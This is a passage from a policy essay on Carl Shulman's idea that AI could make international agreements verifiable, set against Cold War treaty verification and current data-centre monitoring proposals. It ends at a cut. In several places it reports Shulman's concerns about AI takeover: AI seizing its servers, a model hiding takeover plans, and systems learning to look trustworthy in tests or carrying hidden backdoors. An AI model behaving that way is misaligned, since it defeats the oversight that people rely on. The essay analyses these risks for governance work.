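# Carl Shulman on verifying treaties with AI, compared with Cold War arms control

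## Shulman's argument that AI could make agreements checkable

Carl Shulman is an independent researcher, trained in philosophy and law, who studies how advanced AI could change economies, governments and the balance of power between states. In interviews from 2023 and 2024, he argued that the major powers share an interest in developing AI more slowly at its most dangerous stage, and that they could do so if each could see the others holding back too. He also suggested that AI systems may be easier to examine than people, which might make it possible to use them to check agreements.

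Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. In the United States, different offices do these two tasks. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), when a president submits a treaty to the Senate, the State Department must supply a formal assessment of verification, and Congress will probably also receive a monitoring assessment from the intelligence agencies.

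States collect much of their evidence through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, used to monitor another state without entering its territory. The phrase first appeared in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, neither that treaty nor several later ones that use the phrase define it. The 1972 agreements forbade each side from deliberately hiding things from the other's sensors. On-site inspection is a visit or permanent presence by the other side's inspectors at a declared or suspected site. The superpowers agreed on some early limits without such inspections. Glaser (2022), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, quotes the arms control scholar Allan Krass, who found it very ironic that techniques developed for planning a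 war had made this possible.

### Why going slower would depend on trust

Shulman expects an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems that can do AI research speed up the development of their successors, so that years of progress happen in months. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that competition is the only reason to go through this period in a few months instead of a couple of years. At the faster pace, humans would have little time to audit the new systems or to stop them from seizing control of the servers they run on. He said that if going slower averted a 10% risk of catastrophe, a delay of one, two or three years would clearly be worthwhile. The 10% was hypothetical. In the same interview, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

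A rough calculation (not Shulman's) shows that the claim assumes people look decades ahead. Suppose they care about the benefits of advanced AI over the next *T* years. Rushing forfeits a tenth of those benefits on average, and a delay of *d* years forfeits *d* years of them, so the delay is worthwhile when *d* is less than *T*/10. A three-year delay is therefore worthwhile for anyone who looks more than 30 years ahead, or more than 60 if the delay removes only half of the risk. A leader who thinks only about the next decade would break even at a delay of one year. Shulman himself recognizes the pressure to move quickly. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he said that voters would probably demand faster growth if they knew it would soon cure diseases that were killing people.

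The larger obstacle in his account is distrust. No major power wants AI to overthrow its government. But a country whose AI runs its factories and laboratories could become strong enough that a rival without such an economy would be helpless against it. So a government that would prefer everyone to slow down may speed up because it fears the others won't slow down. Shulman thinks the danger grows as the race gets closer. A country with a lead of a year or two can put off building an automated army that might one day turn on it. When the others catch up, it has less time to wait.

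Shared evidence of danger could ease this problem. Shulman gives the example of researchers who probe a model's internal workings and find that it plans to take over the world if it gets the chance. He called such evidence "doubly beneficial" because it makes a government more willing to cooperate and more confident that its rival, seeing the same facts, will cooperate too.

This argument can be put in terms of game theory, though the framing is not Shulman's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so learning that the other is holding back does not change its choice. If racing looks dangerous enough to both sides, they are instead in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Either side may still race if it doubts the other, and verification can reduce that doubt.

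Shulman's example of scientific consensus changing policy is climate change, where decades of research produced action, but less than he thinks optimal. AI may be a harder case, since a system that has learned to look trustworthy in tests would hide the behaviour that could persuade governments. He also worries that as safety work brings the apparent risk down to 1% or 0.1%, people will round it to zero, giving the party most willing to gamble a reason to start again. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of nuclear treaties as a model for AI ones, argues that states will probably accept less burdensome checks for AI than they did for nuclear weapons while AI security remains a low priority, though that could change as the risks become more pressing.

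The last step in the argument, as Shulman told Patel, is that a slower pace would give governments time to set up "mutual transparency" and play an "iterated tit for tat" instead of a single prisoner's dilemma. In tit-for-tat, each side cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates if the other stops. This works only if each side can see what the other did last time, and if enough rounds remain for future cooperation to be worth more than one successful cheat. There would be few rounds in an intelligence explosion that ends within a few months.

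States need time to build trust, but agreeing to take that time already requires some trust. Shulman's partial answer is to prepare early. He told 80,000 Hours that if governments want to be able to track where AI chips are, they must build the infrastructure years in advance, in addition to negotiating treaties and working out how to enforce them.

However, more information does not always calm a race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to skimp on safety to win. They found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, and were surprised to find that more information can too. But their model describes an open race, and knowing how far a competitor has got is different from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. The result is a reason to be careful about transparency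 before there is an agreement to check.

### An early pause and a binding deal

Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though someone with these views might be expected to support it. In the second of his 2024 interviews with 80,000 Hours, he said he would place himself among the supporters of the later statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but not of the pause letter.

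His main reason is timing. Having six months instead of two matters far more when AI is close to automating its own development than it did in 2023, and by then, clear evidence of what AI can do would make governments more willing to act. Willingness to pause is also limited, and an early pause may use it up. If the pause is voluntary, the most worried companies stop while the least worried carry on and gain influence. Similarly, he argued that because the United States and its allies led in chip technology, a pause on their side alone would shift influence to countries that did not take part. The letter covered the training of large models but not the building of chip factories and server farms, so competitors could have used the time to catch up, leaving everyone less room for caution in a closer race.

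Shulman said the best option might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time AI fully automates AI research. His second choice was a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety, and he thought a very close race between companies might be the worst. He said he might see a pause differently if it were a binding agreement backed by all the great powers. He also welcomed the US executive order of the time, which required developers to report on their training of powerful new models, because it let the government see what was happening without slowing development much.

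### Agreements about AI and agreements checked by AI

Participants in this debate claim both that agreements about AI need verification and that AI could help verify agreements on any subject. These two claims are easy to confuse.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while preserving access to current, safe applications. Each party would want to verify that the others had stopped, but that need does not show that an AI inspector, meaning an AI system that gathers or judges evidence of compliance, would work. Human inspectors might be able to verify such a treaty without AI, and an AI inspector might be useful for a treaty about missiles.

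The need for checkable agreements is the part of this argument that Shulman has written about for longest. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) discussed the objection that regulation would fail to slow AI, just as attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had sometimes failed, and how the two cases differ. People sometimes confuse this paper, which he wrote alone, with a later one he wrote with Stuart Armstrong. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* cites the 2009 paper to support the claim that private AI developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. People discussing the paper online also credit it with raising lie detection and other advanced forms of transparency, but doubt that governments would tolerate them.

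Shulman and Armstrong (2011) were more pessimistic about verification than Shulman's recent interviews might lead one to expect. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment that others can identify. AI research, they wrote, can go ahead with only skilled people and computers. To verify an agreement, states would therefore need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and machines throughout one another's territory. They thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, and that they would find it harder to do. (The description of the inputs has dated somewhat. By 2023 Shulman was telling Patel that large server farms are identifiable, and that the centralised supply chain for chips offers an opening for global regulation.)

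The 2011 abstract suggests that early AI systems might make these problems tractable. If early systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else and so "go slow" afterwards. This differs from the mechanism people now have in mind. The winners would enforce the rules, so it does not show how two rivals of similar strength could check each other.

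Shulman's statements about how rivals could use AI to check agreements are briefer and more guarded than summaries of his position tend to be. When Patel asked whether progress in AI might provide a way to verify other parties' intentions or capabilities, Shulman said it could in a number of ways, but that none would help in the scenario they were discussing, where hostile AIs had already subverted every system. In the first 80,000 Hours interview, it was the host, Rob Wiblin, who suggested that advancing technology might bring "a very big increase" in people's ability to make agreements and monitor one another, so that countries could give up some income for a safer, slower transition. Shulman did not address monitoring in his reply. He had "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at the maximum possible speed, but said that countries would first have to solve the problem of cooperation.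 He thought a significant slowdown was possible if the great powers could agree on ways to limit the fear of a sudden military advantage, but he gave no probability.

Shulman makes the argument most directly in the second interview, where he told 80,000 Hours that AI could greatly change deals between businesses or countries, partly because it "has the potential to be more transparent than humans". This is plausible because researchers can copy an AI system, put the copies through thousands of staged situations and look inside them for signs of deception, which no one can do to a diplomat or a general. Shulman attached a large condition, that the parties must be able to verify the AI's honesty themselves or through people they trust, and he thinks a hidden backdoor could defeat their checks.

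A rival that can examine a state's AI does not necessarily learn what the state itself is doing. It would learn this if the state's army and industry ran on AI that the rival could examine, or if both sides accepted an AI inspector and gave it access to the relevant evidence. Shulman comes closest to the first possibility. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that American allies such as the Netherlands, which makes machines essential for advanced chips, should learn to verify the behaviour of American models and might station personnel at the data centres. He also imagined "inspectors from multiple states" examining the code and training data of a shared AI.

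What Shulman describes in these remarks resembles on-site inspection. Any comparison with Cold War inspections is an inference from what he said, and he did not claim here that AI would outperform Cold War inspectors. When he and Armstrong compared AI with nuclear arms control in 2011, they concluded that AI would be harder to verify.

### How good the detection would have to be

A simple calculation, which is not part of Shulman's argument, illustrates why the difficulty matters so much. Suppose a state gains *g* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the others catch it, both relative to complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. The state does better on average by complying when this is negative, which happens when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

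| Case | *g* | *L* | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Decisive prize | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| Decisive prize, weak sanctions | 36 | 1 | 97% |
| Decisive prize, very heavy sanctions | 36 | 144 | 20% |

The Foreign Service Journal warns that states may have an incentive to cheat if violations can't be detected. The table shows how much this depends on what a state would gain by cheating. Inspectors who would miss four violations in five are nearly good enough to deter cheating when the gain is modest, but they can miss only about one in ten when it is decisive.

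AI may be one of the hard cases for two reasons. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* observes that some arms control agreements rest partly on each side accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race which might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. That makes *g* large. Shulman and Armstrong add that states can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, whereas a secret intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand sanctions. This is the problem of breakout, in which a state breaks an agreement and gains a decisive advantage before the others can respond, and it makes *L* small.

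Shared evidence of danger has the opposite effect. Suppose the secret project might end in a catastrophe in which the cheating state would lose 100. If its leaders put the risk at 10%, the value of cheating undetected falls from 36 to about 22, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating (with *L* at 4) falls from 90% to 85%. If they put the risk at 25%, the value falls to 2 and the chance of detection needed falls to 33%. So the experiments Shulman wants could help a treaty as much as a great improvement in inspection would, provided the leaders believe the results.

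Checking over a longer period also makes detection more likely. If each quarterly check has a 20% chance of exposing a continuing violation, two checks in six months have a 36% chance of exposing it, and eleven checks over almost three years have a 91% chance. These figures assume that the checks are independent, which is optimistic, because a hiding place good enough to escape the first check may well escape the other ten.

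## Checking a treaty from outside with satellites, sensors and AI

The United States and the Soviet Union built their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons around what each could see from outside the other's borders. They signed two agreements in May 1972. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the talks that produced it, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into ways of verifying such agreements without access to the other side's territory.

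How well satellites could verify a treaty depended heavily on what the negotiators chose to limit. Silos take months to dig and missile submarines take years to build, and both are big enough to count from orbit. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the Interim Agreement did not limit their number.

In Article V of the Interim Agreement, as printed in *1972 SALT I* (1972), each side also agrees not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". The ABM Treaty contains the same promises. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

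Both countries also kept to SALT II, the successor signed in 1979, until 1986, although the US Senate never ratified it. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) treats this as a precedent for arms control by satellite. It also says that both SALT agreements provided for short-notice inspections, which seems to conflict with the State Department's account of the 1972 agreements. Radio signals from missile tests were easier to hide than silos. The Soviet Union encoded these signals, which could stop the United States from telling whether a missile was a new type that broke SALT II (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*).

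### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The best-known success of national technical means came in mid-1983, when US satellites found a radar station near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outward, because one deep inside could help run a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk station stood almost 3,000 miles from the northeastern border, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, and cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery.

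Soviet officials replied that the station was for tracking objects in space. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists thought the dispute depended on how one interpreted Soviet intentions, which no photograph could settle. Yet by December 1986 the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev had conceded, in an internal note published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland. The following year Soviet officials gave visitors a tour of the site, a gesture that the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* called virtually unheard of for a secret military installation.

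Construction stopped in October 1988. The United States had refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the station came down, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle it without conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that his foreign minister had admitted "a clear violation" that October and that dismantling began the following May. It had taken more than six years from the discovery to get the admission, and nearly seven for dismantling to begin.

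The delay did little harm, because one radar could not win the Soviet Union a war. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines that were very hard to attack, and that the radar was large and vulnerable. A similar delay over a secret AI project would be more dangerous, because a dispute as long as the one over Krasnoyarsk could outlast the intelligence explosion that Shulman expects.

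### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, bans developing and possessing biological weapons but had no system of verification. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its own programme. Shulman told Patel that the programme had "something like 50,000 people". He gave that rough figure in conversation, but even a programme a tenth of that size would have been very large to keep secret.

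Satellites could photograph the buildings, but compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention depends on what happens inside them and why. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that under the general purpose criterion, everything relevant to the Convention is prohibited unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) adds that because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, some experts think true verification may be impossible.

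An AI treaty could face both kinds of problem. Satellites may be able to find a large data centre, as they found the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they can't show whether its chips are training a prohibited model or running a permitted one.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The history of nuclear test treaties shows how better sensors can reduce the need for inspections. In the early 1960s the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore did not ban underground tests. In 1974 they agreed to cap underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, a size that seismometers could monitor from a distance. However, seismometers can measure an explosion's size but not its purpose. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) recounts that the cap left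 out "peaceful" nuclear explosions, meant for jobs such as excavation, and that the 1976 treaty that closed this loophole introduced on-site inspections.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* notes that the treaty would authorise inspections to investigate events detected by remote stations, but that it is not on track to enter into force. Its monitoring network is nonetheless working, and more than 300 of the 337 planned facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) are certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, which had a yield below one kiloton.

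Very small explosions remain difficult to verify. The 2026 study proposes using machine learning to estimate their yield from the gamma rays they leave behind, and satellite images of the preparations to help date the test. It suggests that a low yield limit might be easier to verify than a total ban, though the limit might do less to stop states modernising their weapons.

### What AI adds to the sensors

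Satellites and seismometers collect far more data than human analysts can study closely. Shulman told Patel that abundant AI labour could go through audio and video and follow what individual people were doing. He was describing how an AI that had seized power might suppress a rebellion, but the same labour could examine every image of every missile base, or compare satellite images with shipping records, electricity use and scientific papers. Comparing them might raise suspicions about a building that looks ordinary in each source alone.

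Combining sources has helped in tests, though not always by much. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (2025) tested a model on seismic events in the Pacific Northwest. Using one station's recording at a time, the model correctly identified 80% of explosions and 84% of earthquakes. Combining the recordings of each event raised those figures to 84% and 87%.

Some of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the catalogue used to check its answers. The model disagreed with the catalogue on 608 events listed as explosions, and in 17 cases it did so confidently and consistently across more than two stations. Six analysts reviewed those 17 and unanimously judged five to be earthquakes and only four to be explosions. Researchers can't measure a detector's error rate precisely without knowing the right answers, and secret weapons programmes provide very few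 of them.

Overall accuracy can also mislead. If one site in a thousand is breaking a treaty, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate, even though it misses every violation. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compared how well seven algorithms sorted events into seven classes, including nuclear explosions. The best was right 93.5% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many nuclear explosions it missed.

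False alarms already take up analysts' time in test-ban monitoring. The network's stations are far apart, and the automatic system sometimes combines unrelated tremors into an event that never happened. Human experts spot these false events by looking for stations that should have detected the event but didn't. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) proposes building this reasoning into the software to remove most of the false events before an analyst sees them.

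The largest of the recent tests concerned methane leaks. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) ran a model on 20,000 satellite scenes in which NASA scientists expected few plumes or none. The model made 1,158 detections that the researchers could not confirm. They give the rate as about 0.07 per scene, although 1,158 divided by 20,000 is closer to 0.06. They treat the rate as an upper limit on false alarms, because some of the plumes may have been real. Each scene covers 120 by 120 kilometres, so at these rates one pass over a country the size of Russia would produce roughly 70 to 80 false alarms. Weapons programmes, unlike methane leaks, are also deliberately hidden.

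### Ten violators among 10,000 sites

The number of false alarms matters because violations are rare. Imagine a treaty that covers 10,000 sites, 10 of which are violating it. A detector catches 95% of the violating sites and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 9 or 10 violating sites and about 100 compliant ones, so only about one flag in eleven is correct.

| Detector | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of flags that are real |
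|---|---|---|---|
| 10% false alarms | 9.5 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% false alarms | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1% false alarms, then a second independent check just as good | 9.0 | 1 | 90% |

If each of the 109 flags in the main example took an expert a month to investigate, checking them all would take about nine years of expert work. The New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year, and at that rate inspectors would need six years to visit every flagged site. AI could make it practical to follow up on every flag by studying years of old images, requesting new ones and looking for innocent explanations. If this second check were as good as the first and made different mistakes, it would leave about ten sites, which inspectors could visit in seven months.

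*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes the same two-stage approach for checking whether satellites carry nuclear warheads. An inspecting spacecraft would direct a beam at each satellite and look for signs of nuclear fission. At the proposed false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, at most about 10 satellites without warheads would need a second inspection, either from about half a kilometre away or with a stronger dose of radiation. These are design calculations, and they don't depend on AI.

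A second check helps much less if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose a third of the innocent sites that the detector flags look like violations, as a vaccine factory can look like a bioweapons plant, and the second check flags them again. Then about 34 innocent sites would remain alongside the 9 violators, and only one flag in five would be real. More images of the outside may never resolve such cases. False alarms also create a political danger. If nobody is cheating, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate still flags 100 sites, and a government that wants to leave the treaty can use the most suspicious-looking one as its excuse.

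### Monitoring without inspectors

Some researchers propose doing without inspectors. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Russia had already suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. Morić and Korda propose keeping the treaty's limits and verifying them by satellite, with help from the country being observed. That country would open its silo doors as satellites passed overhead and paint identifying codes on its bombers and mobile launchers, and AI would help to find, classify and count the aircraft. Radar satellites would also produce images through the cloud and darkness that delayed the discovery at Krasnoyarsk.

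They admit that the scheme would leave some uncertainty. If a country uncovered the top of a missile, a satellite might count the objects inside, which would give an upper limit on its warheads, but could not tell real warheads from decoys. They argue that an imperfect agreement would be easier to negotiate than one with inspections, and would make deception more expensive. This seems right for silos and bombers, which are large and limited in number, but less convincing for weapons in storage, where satellites would mainly observe the traffic in and out.

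The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that states could use open data and widely available monitoring tools to demonstrate their own compliance without a treaty. That could build confidence in what a state chooses to show, but it would do less to rule out a secret site elsewhere, which a suspicious rival would worry about most.

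### The American proposal for bioweapons

On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead efforts to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprising change of direction, because the United States had rejected a verification protocol in 2001 after years of negotiation. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel found both enthusiasm and strong scepticism among experts about how much AI could help, but none who thought it could fill the Convention's verification gap by itself.

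Very little has come of the proposal. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by a long-standing participant in the Convention's meetings, the United States submitted no working paper on it. Instead, it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed discussion questions such as "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states complete their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he did not mention it when he discussed verification itself at the end of his speech. The speakers avoided a question about how anyone would make sure that such a system worked.

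The wider negotiations have moved further. By February 2026 there was broad agreement that the Convention's 2027 review conference should set up a working group on compliance and verification, though the United States wanted to limit the group's scope. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding". The reports from that session do not mention the American AI system. Negotiators had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text, and a final week of talks was due to begin on 7 December 2026.

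### Faked evidence and first strikes

AI could help the cheater as well as the monitor. A state could use it to design better camouflage, time its work around satellite passes, or fill public sources with false documents and images. The usual reply is that a cheater has to deceive every sensor at once, because a single suspicious reading is enough to alert the monitor. A fake photograph online does not change what a rival's own satellite records. And if an agreement forbids concealment, as the 1972 agreements did, a state caught hiding something has already violated it.

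This reply is strongest where cheating involves large construction projects, which leave many traces, and weaker for a small laboratory or a piece of software. A cheater who obtained a copy of the monitor's detector could test disguises against it until one worked. The monitor could keep its detector secret, but would then struggle to convince others that an alarm was genuine.

The other objection is that a monitoring system that searches the world for hidden weapons could also help an enemy attack them. Shulman told Patel that AI might be able to work out from sensor data where nuclear submarines are hiding, so that an enemy could strike them first. It might also find the missiles that countries such as India and Pakistan move around by truck to protect them from a surprise attack. He was discussing how AI could strengthen one side in a war, and did not present this as an objection to verification.

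One reply is that a treaty can require a count without continuous tracking. Morić and Korda propose counting submarines in port and mobile launchers at their bases, where they are visible anyway. The parties could also exchange some of the data weeks late, when it would still show how many launchers a country had but would be of little use for targeting. These rules would limit monitoring under the treaty, but would not stop either side from secretly using the same satellites and software to search the oceans and forests. The Federation of American Scientists could dismiss the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1984 because the submarines were safe. If AI made submarines easy to find, a violation of that size could matter much more.

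## Inspecting on site without exposing secrets

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not see what was inside a sealed canister leaving a missile factory, so the two governments stationed inspectors at each other's factory gates. For 13 years, up to 30 Americans at a time lived beside a plant in Votkinsk, west of the Urals, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. They were not allowed into the factories, but they could check anything leaving that was large enough to hold a banned missile.

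Votkinsk was a difficult case because it was legally building the SS-25, a long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. An X-ray machine at the gate imaged one section of the missile, enough to tell the two types apart without showing the whole design. The inspectors could also have up to eight canisters opened each year.

Article XI of the INF Treaty let each side make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of 185. Each side could also make separate visits to check the first declarations and watch missiles being destroyed. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

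START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count what remained. Under START I, which provided for 12 types of inspection and exhibition, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009. New START ended the permanent presence. Its Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors checked the declared number of missiles and counted the warheads on one of them, two jobs that had needed separate visits under START I. Type Two inspections covered weapons in storage and former sites.

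| Treaty | Main yearly quota for each side | Inspectors living at a factory |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 20, later 15, later 10 | Yes |
| START I | 28 (15 to check data, 10 to count warheads, 3 at former sites) | Yes |
| New START | 18 (10 Type One, 8 Type Two) | No |

The US State Department counted 328 inspections by the two sides under New START.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

According to the summary in *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it doesn't intend to cheat. The problem is worst when rivals can't monitor an activity from outside and when permitted and prohibited work take place in the same buildings.

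An example with invented numbers shows how this can rule out an agreement. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 to each side, and the host loses 2 in exposed secrets for every ten percentage points of detection. In the earlier calculation, inspectors needed a 20% chance of catching a cheat when the prize was modest and 90% when it was decisive. The host would therefore lose 4 in the modest case, which leaves the treaty worth having, and 18 in the decisive case, which doesn't. If inspectors could learn the same facts with half the exposure, the host would lose only 9 in the decisive case, and the treaty would be just worthwhile.

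Managed access rules let inspectors confirm an agreed fact while the host hides unrelated secrets. Under the START treaties, the host draped covers over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 allows a host to shroud equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device that would measure the plutonium in a container and show the inspectors only a red or green light, but never put it into use.

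### A sealed system that gives one answer

Shulman has observed that an AI can forget confidential information and a person can't. He was talking about robot nannies, which would see a family's private life, and did not apply the point to treaties. But an AI inspector could use the same property to extend managed access to evidence that no host would show a foreign official. In outline, it would work like this:

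1. Both sides examine the system and agree on a question, such as whether a laboratory has trained a model above a certain size.
2. The host gives the system the secret data in a sealed room on the host's own territory.
3. The system works out the answer and puts it in a format that leaves no space for anything else. The host checks the message before it goes out.
4. The two sides erase the system's memory.

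The first step is difficult because neither side may be able to prove that a processor has no hidden functions. A 2026 proposal for data centres, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, tries to avoid the problem. The host keeps its records and gives the inspecting side only hashes of them, which are short codes that change if the records change but don't reveal their contents. The inspecting side can later pick some of the hashes at random and require the host to put the matching records into a secure environment, which releases only what the two sides have agreed to disclose. Each side relies on its own safeguards and cross-checks, and the only parts that both must trust are simple analogue components that they can inspect.

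Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every external cable of a data centre to compute such hashes for all data entering or leaving it. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds recomputation, in which a second computer repeats a sample of the work to confirm that the host ran what it declared. If 1% of the outputs break the rules, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, however large the data centre is. If only 0.1% break the rules, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks.

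Comparing hashes and repeating calculations are ordinary computing and don't require an AI inspector. AI would be useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether unfamiliar code is a disguised training run, or whether a laboratory's experiments have a peaceful purpose. Mistakes on these questions would also be the hardest to notice, because nobody on the inspecting side would see the evidence.

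Erasing the evidence may be hard. In an early trial, engineers reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe one rack of AI servers and left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched, though removing the long-term storage beforehand might cut the time to less than an hour. The host can also limit what leaks before the wipe by restricting the connection to the outside. At a thousand bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250 years. But a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds to send and could be worth more to a rival than the model.

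The whole idea has only had narrow tests so far. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks, but notes that it doesn't show the approach would work for a whole treaty with a hostile state.

### Checking data centres

Verifying an agreement to limit AI development would require checking that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks and covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. To check declared uses, inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a data centre is using and then test them. To rule out undeclared uses, they have to account for the remaining computing time at known data centres and look for hidden ones.

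Counting chips is the simplest part of an inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, the chips could transmit their locations. The study favours tracking chips over searching for secret sites, because inspectors are unlikely to lose track of a chip they have followed from the factory.

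Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence for finding out what the chips are doing. Three depend on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Several weak layers could together make a strong check. If each had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and they failed independently, the six together would have an 88% chance. But they may not be independent, since a state that can silence whistleblowers can probably also coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

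The layers that depend on people could be ready soonest. The hardware layers are more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified, for confidential checks. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. Even after five years, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

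Some of the hardware is now in trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running a testbed on older H100 servers. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring in Lucid's testbed, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. Both trials are small and run by people who want the technology to succeed, but Lucid's is more convincing because the attackers control the plan.

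Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Tapping the much faster connections inside is harder. A complete verifiable data centre is still only a recommendation, according to the think tank IFP, which also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

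### Plan A

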